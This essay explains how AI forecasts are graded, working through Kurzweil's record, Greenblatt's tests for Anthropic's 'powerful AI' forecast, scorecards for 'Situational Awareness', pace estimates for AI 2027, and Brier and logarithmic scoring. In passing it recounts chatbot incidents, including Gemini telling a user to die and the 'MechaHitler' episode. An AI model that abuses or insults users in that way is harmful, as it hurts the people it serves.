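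This success doesn't carry over directly to blog posts, because the agents discarded about eight out of nine questions. Someone grading Kokotajlo cannot discard that share of his claims and present the rest as his record. The agents began with 14,073 rough questions whose general meaning was clear but whose wording was too loose to judge. They rewrote all of them, and other agents then rejected any that were ambiguous, dull or hard to check. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the remaining questions and still found 12 ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

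Claims that something did not happen are still hard to grade. FutureSearch, the company behind the question-writing system, explains in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* that a search with no results is weak evidence, especially for obscure events. Gemini 3 Pro also tended to rely on the short extracts on a search page, while Opus 4.5 sometimes looked for an archived copy of the original. The human checker needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, Spicer's 35 claims would have taken more than seven hours instead of one.

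### Why graders reach different verdicts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated predictions, and graders disagree widely about how many came true. By his own count, he got 127 out of 147 right. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge 172 predictions for 2009 from a 1999 book (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013). Nine people replied to him directly, and a separate group graded the predictions through Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 new volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results. In a 2022 review of well-known futurists, the programmer Dan Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions much more harshly.

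| Grader | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | the same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59, for various dates | 7% | 93% |

The results vary partly because the graders assessed different predictions. But the two groups of volunteers graded the same 172 statements on the same five-point scale, and their results still differed by 12 percentage points.

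Graders sometimes disagree because they divide the text differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a volunteer described marking the first half false and the second half true. That counts as one success out of two, but a grader who treated the prediction as a single claim might give it partial credit or none. The effect grows with the length of the sentence. If a sentence makes four claims and three come true, one grader might record 75%, another might call it a near miss, and a third might call it false because one claim failed.

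Luu took the last approach and judged predictions exactly as written. His grading of nine technology predictions that Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made in 2004 shows how much this choice matters. Luu counted 4.5 of them as right when he read them literally, and between 7 and 8 when he gave credit for getting the direction right, although his view of the facts was the same both times.

Graders also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Arb gave full marks to a passage in which Asimov said that computers "may well" serve human creativity. Luu would have left it out, because no outcome could have shown it to be false. Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned Arb's study, concluded that the science fiction writers had done fine overall. By his count, Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time and Robert Heinlein about 35%. He excluded near misses and ambiguous cases from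 these figures, and Luu objected that near misses should count as misses.

How partial hits are counted can change a forecaster's success rate even when the grades stay the same. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, has graded 69 of its own predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gives its success rate as 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Excluding partial hits from the total, as Karnofsky did, would give 59%. For Kokotajlo's 35 claims, the same three methods give 54%, 67% and 73%. Anyone comparing two forecasters has to use the same method for both.

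Graders sometimes disagree about a forecast because they disagree about the present. Commenters on Armstrong's study suggested that volunteers might not know how far some technologies had spread, and that Kurzweil might overestimate it. They also noticed that he seemed to call things "common" when people could merely buy them. Better evidence could settle the first kind of disagreement, but the second depends on what Kurzweil meant by the word. Like anyone who grades their own forecasts, Kurzweil also had an interest in the result. Armstrong thought he was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at judging his own record.

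### Assessing a prediction before its deadline

Grading usually has to wait for the date to pass, but a reader can make a vague prediction testable well before then. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried this with Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. He first had to work out how firmly Anthropic was predicting it. In a blog post about the AI policy recommendations it sent to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, but in the recommendations it said only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed a probability of about 50%.

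For the meaning of "powerful AI", he used an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do at a computer. It works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Most of this is hard to check, so Greenblatt asked what work such a system could take over, and arrived at three tests:

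- It can do all or virtually all AI research and development, with progress at least as fast as human researchers would make.
- In most scientific fields, it can do virtually all the research work at a given company that people could do remotely.
- It can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people could do remotely.

Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. That is a generous reading of "early 2027", which he would have taken to mean the first four months. His rule is also generous because it would not count the prediction as clearly false if AI could do all AI research by then but could not replace most office workers, even though that would not fit Amodei's description. Secrecy could also delay a verdict, since a company might use such a system internally before telling anyone.

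An earlier prediction by Amodei might have served as a test. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thinks this did not come true, although he calls the situation complicated, and he also considers it a poor measure. Even a prediction with an exact percentage can be a poor guide to what people want to know. At Anthropic, AI was probably writing most of the code that staff kept, yet employees reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

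With no other milestones from Anthropic, Greenblatt derived some himself. He started from the scenario AI 2027, where AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. He judged that the real world of October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025, which left 27 months of the story still to happen. To reach powerful AI by March 2027, the world would have to get through them in 17 months. He therefore shortened the remaining timeline to about 60% of its length and read off what should happen along the way:

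| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do at the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | (starting point) |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5x | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | All or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | All or virtually all AI research and development |
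| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

These are his guesses about what Anthropic should expect, and Anthropic never endorsed them. They assume fairly smooth progress, so someone who expected a sudden breakthrough could miss every earlier milestone and still hope to be right about the last one.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was that METR's 50% time horizon was on course to reach only about 16 hours by the end of 2026. He guessed that the equivalent for real work inside an AI company was half as long, or about one working day. He therefore expected AI in December 2026 to be roughly where the Anthropic timeline puts it in March. He also doubted that the last steps would be quick, because making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%.

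Progress since then has fallen between the two timelines. Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours on METR's scale by May 2026. By Greenblatt's conversion, that corresponds to day-long tasks, which arrived about two months later than in the Anthropic timeline and seven months earlier than he expected. The next milestone was two-week tasks in June. These would correspond to about 160 hours, far beyond the limit of METR's tests, so the most objective check available stopped working just as the two timelines were moving far apart.

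The speed-up figures are no clearer. The 4x from Anthropic's April staff survey would put the company well ahead of the June milestone, while Kokotajlo's 2x in August is barely past the March milestone. Greenblatt defined a 2x speed-up as one worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers do their work, including meetings, twice as fast. Staff answering a survey may mean something narrower, such as how quickly they finish a piece of code.

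As of early December 2026, the prediction is still open, with seven months left on Greenblatt's generous deadline. The first of his tests is similar to the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, which Lifland and his colleagues expected in 2027, though their forecast covered the whole year, not just the first half. Greenblatt's 6% should not be read as a current estimate, because he said in advance that he would raise it to about 15% if events kept up with the Anthropic timeline through June 2026.

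### Rival scorecards for "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and predicted an AI arms race between the United States and China. Two people posted scorecards for it in 2026, one in March and the other around June. Comparing the scorecards is a small test of whether graders agree when the text and the period are nearly the same.

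The graders agreed that AI revenue was behind Aschenbrenner's forecast but treated it differently. He had sketched annualised revenue of about $100 billion by mid-2026. The March grader called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because the most generous estimate at the time was $60 billion. A commenter replied that being off by less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially with months still to go, and the grader agreed that the rating seemed a bit harsh. The second grader discussed revenue but left it out of the table of verdicts. Of the eight predictions in that table, three are on track, one is wrong, two are open and two are too early to judge. Including revenue as a miss would have raised the number of wrong predictions from one to two.

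The second grader's figures were also out of date. They put Anthropic at $19 billion to $20 billion and OpenAI at a little over $25 billion. With Wiblin's May figure for Anthropic, the two companies' combined revenue was more than $70 billion a year, and on the path he expected, it would have reached $100 billion within a few months of Aschenbrenner's date. Including other AI companies' revenue would bring the total closer to $100 billion. Aschenbrenner's forecast could reasonably count as wrong, as a near miss or as a good forecast of a trend.

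The only prediction the second grader marked as wrong was that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret methods. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the leading closed ones and much cheaper. A commenter objected that this was still a long way behind, and that investors clearly believed in the closed companies' advantage. The grader had anticipated a similar objection, that the very best models were still closed, but had chosen to grade the prediction as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it. The grader also said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict.

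The choice of claims mattered as much as the grades. A reader of the March scorecard pointed out that it barely covered the arms race, which the reader considered central to the essay, and the grader added a section on it. The two scorecards are less independent than they look. The March grader had Claude do the analysis, the second grader relied heavily on Claude for research and drafting, and the second scorecard cites the first. Where they agree, the reason may be a shared source or a habit of Claude's.

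Much of the argument about open models came from grading two claims as one: that open models would fade, and that closed companies would keep a valuable lead. The second grader conceded to the commenter that the first claim could be wrong even if the second was right. The first was wrong by mid-2026. Whether the second was right depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth to a company or a government, which neither scorecard measured.

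## Measuring the pace of events against a written scenario

The AI 2027 team measured how far the world had moved along their scenario, because counting hits and misses does not show how far events lag behind a forecast. If a scenario puts an event in June and it happens in October, a strict grader marks a miss, and would mark the same miss if the event took another ten years.

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI models to speed up its own research. In the 2025 chapters, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) are impressive but unreliable. Coding automation begins in early 2026. The team wrote the story one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021, then scrapped that draft and wrote another the same way.

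### From a dated story to a speed

Lifland and Kokotajlo explain their method in a footnote to their first grading. A forecaster writes a detailed scenario with dates, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it or going in a very different direction. If events are following the scenario, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving compared with it and speeds up or slows down the rest of the scenario to match. The check has to come before the estimate, because the comparison of speeds means little if events have diverged from the scenario.

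For each number in the scenario, the pace is:

*pace = time the scenario took to reach today's value ÷ time that has really passed*

A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving at half the scenario's speed. Measuring the gap between the scenario and reality in units of time puts quantities as different as a test score and a company's revenue on one scale.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The leading company in the story reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the start, and OpenAI reached it in October, after six. Its valuation therefore grew at 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33, of the scenario's pace. Lifland later gave the team's figure as 0.44. Whole months are too coarse to show which figure is right, since the end of June is almost three months after the start and would give nearly 0.5. Errors of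 this size are common when only a few months have passed, and they shrink over the years.

Readers had started comparing the scenario with events well before the team did. In August 2025 tdko (2025), a forum user, pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, was about 75%, whereas the scenario predicted 85% by the end of that month. OpenAI's new GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks 80% of the time, while a line on the team's graph rose to four hours by the end of the year. At the end of September, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) was more favorable, concluding that essentially everything the scenario predicted for August had now happened, so progress was about a month behind.

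How much a one-month delay matters depends on whether it is a one-off or will keep growing. In the discussion under that post, one participant took the delay to mean that events had needed five months instead of four, or 25% longer. If everything took 25% longer, the dramatic events that the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would come after about 26 months, in June, which is a five-month delay.

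### The grading of 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their own grading of the scenario in February 2026, using evidence up to the end of 2025. They estimated that, overall, the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | well behind |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) | slightly ahead |
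| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) | 0.44 |
| Length of coding task completed 80% of the time | depends on the trajectory used | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Computing power | large increases | mostly as predicted | roughly 1 |
| Speed-up of AI software research due to AI | rising from April 2025 | about the scenario's starting level | 0.17 |

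Lifland has said that revenue and valuation averaged 0.80. Since valuation was at 0.44, revenue must have been at about 1.16. The possible exception on computing power was the largest single training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they could not rule it out because companies reveal so little about this.

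The time horizon has two paces because the team had shared a graph with a mistake in it. METR's measurements were moving at 0.66 times the speed expected from that graph, but at 1.04 times the speed expected from the April 2025 model in a typical run where superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, as in the story. The four-hour line that tdko used came from the graph as first published, so GPT-5's score was strong evidence against the line but weaker evidence against the model. Even with a correct graph, a grader can call the same measurement on schedule or far behind, depending on which model they use to fill in the numbers missing from the scenario. To keep up with the scenario, AI should be able to do tasks of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 according to the old model, and tasks of about a year according to a version of the team's newer one.

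The measured pace on SWE-bench Verified depends heavily on the starting value. Lifland and Kokotajlo started from 72%, so the best model had covered 2.5 of the 13 points to 85%. According to tdko, the record was only about 64% when the scenario came out, which would mean the best model had covered about 11 of 21 points. If the predicted rise was linear, the pace would be 0.19 from the first starting point and about 0.5 from the second.

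The overall figure also depends on how the grader averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted 15 predictions into categories, averaged within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven had a pace of exactly 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%.

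The team preferred to average by category because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it. This is a good reason not to let computing power count for almost half of the total. But weighting every category equally is also a choice, and someone who cares mainly about whether AI is speeding up AI research might look only at that row.

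A pace of 65% means that events moved at 65% of the story's speed, not that the forecast was 65% accurate. At the launch, Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so most of the team expected the world to fall behind it. Kokotajlo's median was then 2028. If the key events come in mid-2027 in the story, 27 months after the start, and in mid-2028 in reality, after 39 months, the pace is 27 ÷ 39, or about 70%. The measured pace was therefore close to what Kokotajlo had expected and much faster than Lifland's median of 2031 implied.

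Claims without numbers did better, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them to be on pace. As the scenario predicted, agents that act as personal assistants appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to find users. Some claims were easy to get right. The graders admitted that the description of how companies train a chatbot to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out. They had more trouble grading a prediction that chatbots would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A chatbot caused the "MechaHitler" episode in 2025, but a footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users provoke, and users had only partly provoked this episode.

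The scenario's clearest miss was the gap between companies. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind in the story, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real leader was at most two months ahead. One reader asked which company they meant and doubted that there was a single leader, since each company was ahead in different areas.

### Stretching the calendar

The last step is to apply the pace to the chapters that have not happened yet. In the scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence fills 2027. The start of that year is 21 months after April 2025, and the end is 33 months after. At 65% speed, those waits become:

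- 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, which is December 2027
- 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months, which is about June 2029

Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if the pace stayed the same. It would last about 18 months instead of 12, because a slower pace lengthens the takeoff as well as delaying it.

AI companies had been adding chips and researchers very quickly, and the forecasters expected both kinds of growth, and therefore the pace of progress, to slow. Simply stretching the scenario's timeline leaves out this slowdown, because it assumes the 2025 pace continues for years. To correct for this, the forecasters first adjusted their model until it produced the stretched takeoff in a world where chips and staff kept growing as before. They then put the expected slowdown back in, which gave new dates of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

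The correction moved the start by about six months and the end by a year. The simple stretch needs only the scenario and a few observations, but the corrected dates also depend on the team's model, so they are not a fully independent check on its results. The model left out the possibility that AI would speed up the design of better chips, which would shorten the takeoff.

### Faster in August, and ahead in November

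In August 2026 the team graded the scenario again for the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of its pace, depending on the measures and the averaging method. They used 75% as a central figure. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo calculated that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Both dates fit a scenario in which the Automated Coder arrives around the end of 2026, about 20 months after the start, since 20 ÷ 0.75 is about 27 months and 20 ÷ 0.6 is about 33.

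Some of the improvement since February came from changing the list. The team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. They also skipped a prediction about the computing budget of the leading Chinese company because they had too little data. Dropping SWE-bench Verified, one of the slowest items, raised the average, while dropping the computing predictions, which were mostly on schedule, probably lowered it. There is a case for removing a test score that was due in mid-2025, since it can't show how fast AI is moving a year later. But the two totals are not strictly comparable, because they cover different sets of predictions.

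If the two pace figures were comparable, they would show a larger acceleration than the rise from 0.65 to 0.75 suggests, because each is an average since April 2025. At a pace of 0.65, events had covered almost 6 months of the scenario in the 9 months to the end of 2025. At 0.75, they had covered 12 months of it after 16 months. They would then have covered about 6 months of the scenario in the latest 7, a pace of nearly 0.9. A forecaster who believes the acceleration is real should use this recent pace instead of the average to estimate when the rest of the scenario would happen.

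Valuations contributed to the rise. Within a few months of the February grading, Lifland considered them about on trend, close to the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026. The figure depended on the source, since OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, while prices on private markets put both OpenAI and Anthropic a little above $1 trillion. Because a round of fundraising can move this item from 0.44 to about 1, it is a noisy measure of the speed of AI research.

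The team thought that their early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but that the next one, "China Wakes Up", had not. In that chapter, the Chinese government unites the country's AI projects and makes getting chips for them a high priority. The team thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. They still considered the chapter's figures for Chinese AI reasonable. The chapter puts China's models about six months behind OpenBrain's best, while the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a gap of about four months, which the team suspected was an underestimate. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security is also good enough by then to stop criminal hacking groups and disloyal staff, and the team judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached that level.

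Their largest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but forecasters who replace a measure after it contradicts their forecast need to scrutinize the measures that supported their forecasts just as closely.

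The next comparison, in November 2026, covered only how much AI itself was speeding up AI progress. Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7x speed-up, assuming that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic, and calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario reaches that level 24 months after its start, and events reached it after 19, so the pace was 24 ÷ 19, or about 1.26 times the scenario's. In February, a closely related measure, the speed-up of software research alone, had the slowest pace of all the measures graded.

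That is a very large change in nine months, and part of it came from new ways of measuring. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3x and 3x. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in multiplicative terms across that range, it contributes between about 1.2x and 2.4x (1.3 and 3, each raised to the power 0.8). A contribution of 1.2x would probably put the world behind the scenario, in which AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

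Outsiders cannot narrow the range much. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the public report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and said the removed material could have helped competitors. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already passed the point its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. The policy defines this as progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI was contributing much. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the report or seen the full version.

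Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, took the November figures to mean that the world was well ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. That is true of this one quantity, but in the team's last comparison across many quantities, in August, the world was somewhat behind.

### The row that may matter most

A critic objected to the February grading's headline figure, which put progress at 65% of the predicted pace on average. The critic argued that the most important part of AI 2027 is how much AI speeds up its own development, because the takeoff in 2027 depends on it. The team estimated that this was at 17% of the predicted pace, while benchmark scores and data centres had raised the average.

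Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was misleading. When they wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already speeding up research noticeably in early 2025. METR then ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The team lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the start. Kokotajlo said the slope of the line was similar to what they had expected, but that the whole line was lower.

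For example, suppose that a quantity starts at 10 in a scenario and rises by 1 a month. In reality it also rises by 1 a month, but better measurements later show that it started at 3. After nine months it is at 12, which the scenario reached after two months, so the pace is 2 ÷ 9, or 0.22, even though the quantity has grown at the predicted rate. After two years it is at 27, which the scenario reached after 17 months, so the pace is 0.71. The measured pace rises without any acceleration in growth because the lag stays at seven months while the elapsed time increases.

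The reply is right that a bad starting estimate makes the pace look worse than the growth, but the starting error still affects the forecast. If AI really was seven months less useful than the team thought in April 2025, then the takeoff should come about seven months later, all else equal, not six times as late, as dividing by 0.17 would imply. A grader could avoid this confusion by reporting the error in the starting value separately from the error in the growth rate.

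Lifland also pointed out that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, so every figure for it is an educated guess. Revenue, which people can observe, had continued to rise faster than in the scenario, and Kokotajlo considered it fairly direct evidence of what AI can do. The critic accepted the correction but drew a different lesson from revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $60 billion a year by then, which the critic considered extraordinary for so young a technology but small if models could do everything their test scores implied.

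### One speed for everything

The parts of the story are not all slowing down together, so stretching its calendar does not fit all of them. In the gradings, revenue is ahead of schedule and the unified Chinese project is missing. If AI earns money sooner than it speeds up research, companies can buy more chips earlier than they do in the story, and the later chapters change in ways that no single multiplier can describe.

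AI agents can also be much better at some kinds of AI research work than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

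These figures are far short of the three working weeks, at 80% success, that AI would need to reach by the end of the year to stay on the scenario's path. Naam adds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly than in the scenario. The comparison is not quite a fair test of the forecast, because the AI 2027 team had predicted results on METR's tidier tasks, and those results were close to schedule on one of the team's two trajectories. But it does weaken the case for inferring a takeoff from those results, because the takeoff depends on AI doing the untidy work as well. The evidence from Anthropic points the other way, but Naam made little use of the company's data because it had not released anything as detailed.

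A deeper problem is that people who disagree about 2027 may have agreed about 2025. One reader said the scenario was two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and then one about a massive leap, and that the first did not imply the second. Another reader, sceptical of the leap, had expected much the same technical progress as the team until the start of 2027. This reader's disagreement began with Agent-2, OpenBrain's second model, which is almost as good as the best human experts at running experiments and as good as a lower-ranking OpenBrain scientist at choosing which to run. A good score for 2025 could not show whether the team or this reader was right about the leap.

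Lifland agreed that there might be no obvious, conclusive sign before the leap, but he expected careful observers to find plenty of evidence. METR's report is the kind of evidence he meant, because AI causes the leap in the scenario by speeding up AI research. If the 1.7x estimate is roughly correct, it is stronger evidence for the scenario than many of the predictions about 2025 that came true. It still does not show that the acceleration will keep growing as it does in the scenario.

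### Fifty-three claims instead of one number

An independent tracker, run by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the team, avoids the multiplier altogether. It splits the scenario into 53 predictions and gives each one a page with the original wording, evidence for and against, and a note on what would change its status. AI agents collect the evidence, at first every month and later every week, and the owner approves each change of status. After about a year, the count was:

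| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The owner reported that 27 of the 53 claims, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track, and said this broadly agreed with the team's 65%. The closeness of the two figures means little, because the first is a share of claims and the second is a speed. Leaving out the nine claims that nobody can test yet would raise the tracker's share to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones as well would raise it to 87%, even though events would be moving no faster. The team's method was meant to produce a new date for the takeoff, which the tracker cannot do.

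The tracker has the advantage of covering security and politics, where the scenario gives few numbers from which to calculate a pace. Its owner wrote that most predictions about AI's abilities were running late, although only four of the 53 predictions had the status "behind", so some of the late ones must have been listed under other statuses. Several dangers, however, had come early. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own, and that this ability was a side effect of training it to code and reason. In the scenario, Agent-2 has this ability in early 2027, and the tracker's owner judged that it had arrived about a year early. By the team's formula, that is a pace of roughly 2. Someone who in February had slowed the whole scenario to 65% speed would have expected the ability around the end of 2027.

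## Scoring forecasts that come with numbers

A scenario gives dates but few probabilities, so its graders must decide what counts as a good result. They have less to decide when a forecaster writes "60%" or "$16 billion", because anyone who applies the same formula once the outcome is known will get the same score.

### Scoring a probability

The most common formula is the Brier score. The grader codes each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

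Because errors are squared, forecasters do best by saying what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying so (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64). Saying 100% would worsen the expected score to 0.20, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.69 either way.

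The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had given it 2.3%. The Brier scores are 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, which look almost equally bad. The logarithmic scores are much further apart, at 2.45 and 3.77, because the experts gave the outcome nearly four times as much probability. A Brier score can't exceed 1, but a logarithmic score has no upper limit, and if an event that a forecaster called impossible happens, the forecaster's average score becomes infinite.

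### Scoring a quantity

Many forecasters give a median and an 80% interval for a quantity such as a test score. Over many questions, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside the intervals. If far fewer do, the forecaster was overconfident. A forecaster could easily cheat this check by giving absurdly wide intervals for four questions out of five and an absurdly narrow one for the fifth, so a grader should also look at how wide the intervals are.

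The grader must also decide how to measure the distance between a median and the outcome. For anything that grows exponentially, ratios work better than differences. Suppose a company's revenue triples every year. A forecaster who expects it to double will underestimate the next year's revenue by $1 billion if revenue starts at $1 billion, and by $30 billion if it starts at $30 billion. The mistake about growth is the same in both cases, and so is the ratio of outcome to forecast, 1.5.

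AI revenue fits this description well. Epoch AI found that simple exponential curves explained 99% of the variation in OpenAI's revenue and 98% in Anthropic's. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August.

Test scores need slightly different treatment because they can't go above 100%. Near the top, it helps to compare failure rates. A model that scores 98% instead of 96% has gained only two points, but it fails half as often.

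### What 421 people expected of 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. The sample therefore fairly represents only people who worry about AI arriving soon.

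The first questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, while the survey was open, so three of the starting scores have two values:

| Benchmark | Best score before (and after) o3 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software bugs | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
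| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect, but this is partly luck, because forecasts made before o3 were typically much too low and those made after it were somewhat too high. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because the final score comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven problems, and newer models might have done better.

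The largest miss was on Cybench, where AI failed 18% of the tasks instead of the expected 38%. Some respondents had thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Others had called the test hard without extrapolating from past scores. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the recorded result was 66.3%, but the corrected result shows that the forecast was almost 13 points too low. The median respondent overestimated AI's score on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified.

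Ajeya Cotra came third. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, members of the project's staff who chose to be named, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench and public concern, and their scores suffered most where they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench. Lifland, who judged the outcomes and chose the scoring method, kept his own rank anonymous.

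### Three risk ratings, worked through

Respondents next estimated the chance that each of OpenAI's risk ratings for its models would rise during 2025. Since 2023 the company had rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical.

| Risk | Possible change | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes | 0.1600 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes | 0.4900 |
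| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes | 0.1225 |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | none, as OpenAI dropped the category | – |

The three squared gaps add up to 0.7725, so the Brier score is 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The logarithmic score is also slightly worse, at 0.715 against 0.693. Epoch AI credited the median respondent with getting cybersecurity and autonomy right, which is fair if a forecast only has to be on the right side of 50%. But 60% and 65% are cautious forecasts, and they improved the score too little to offset the 30% forecast.

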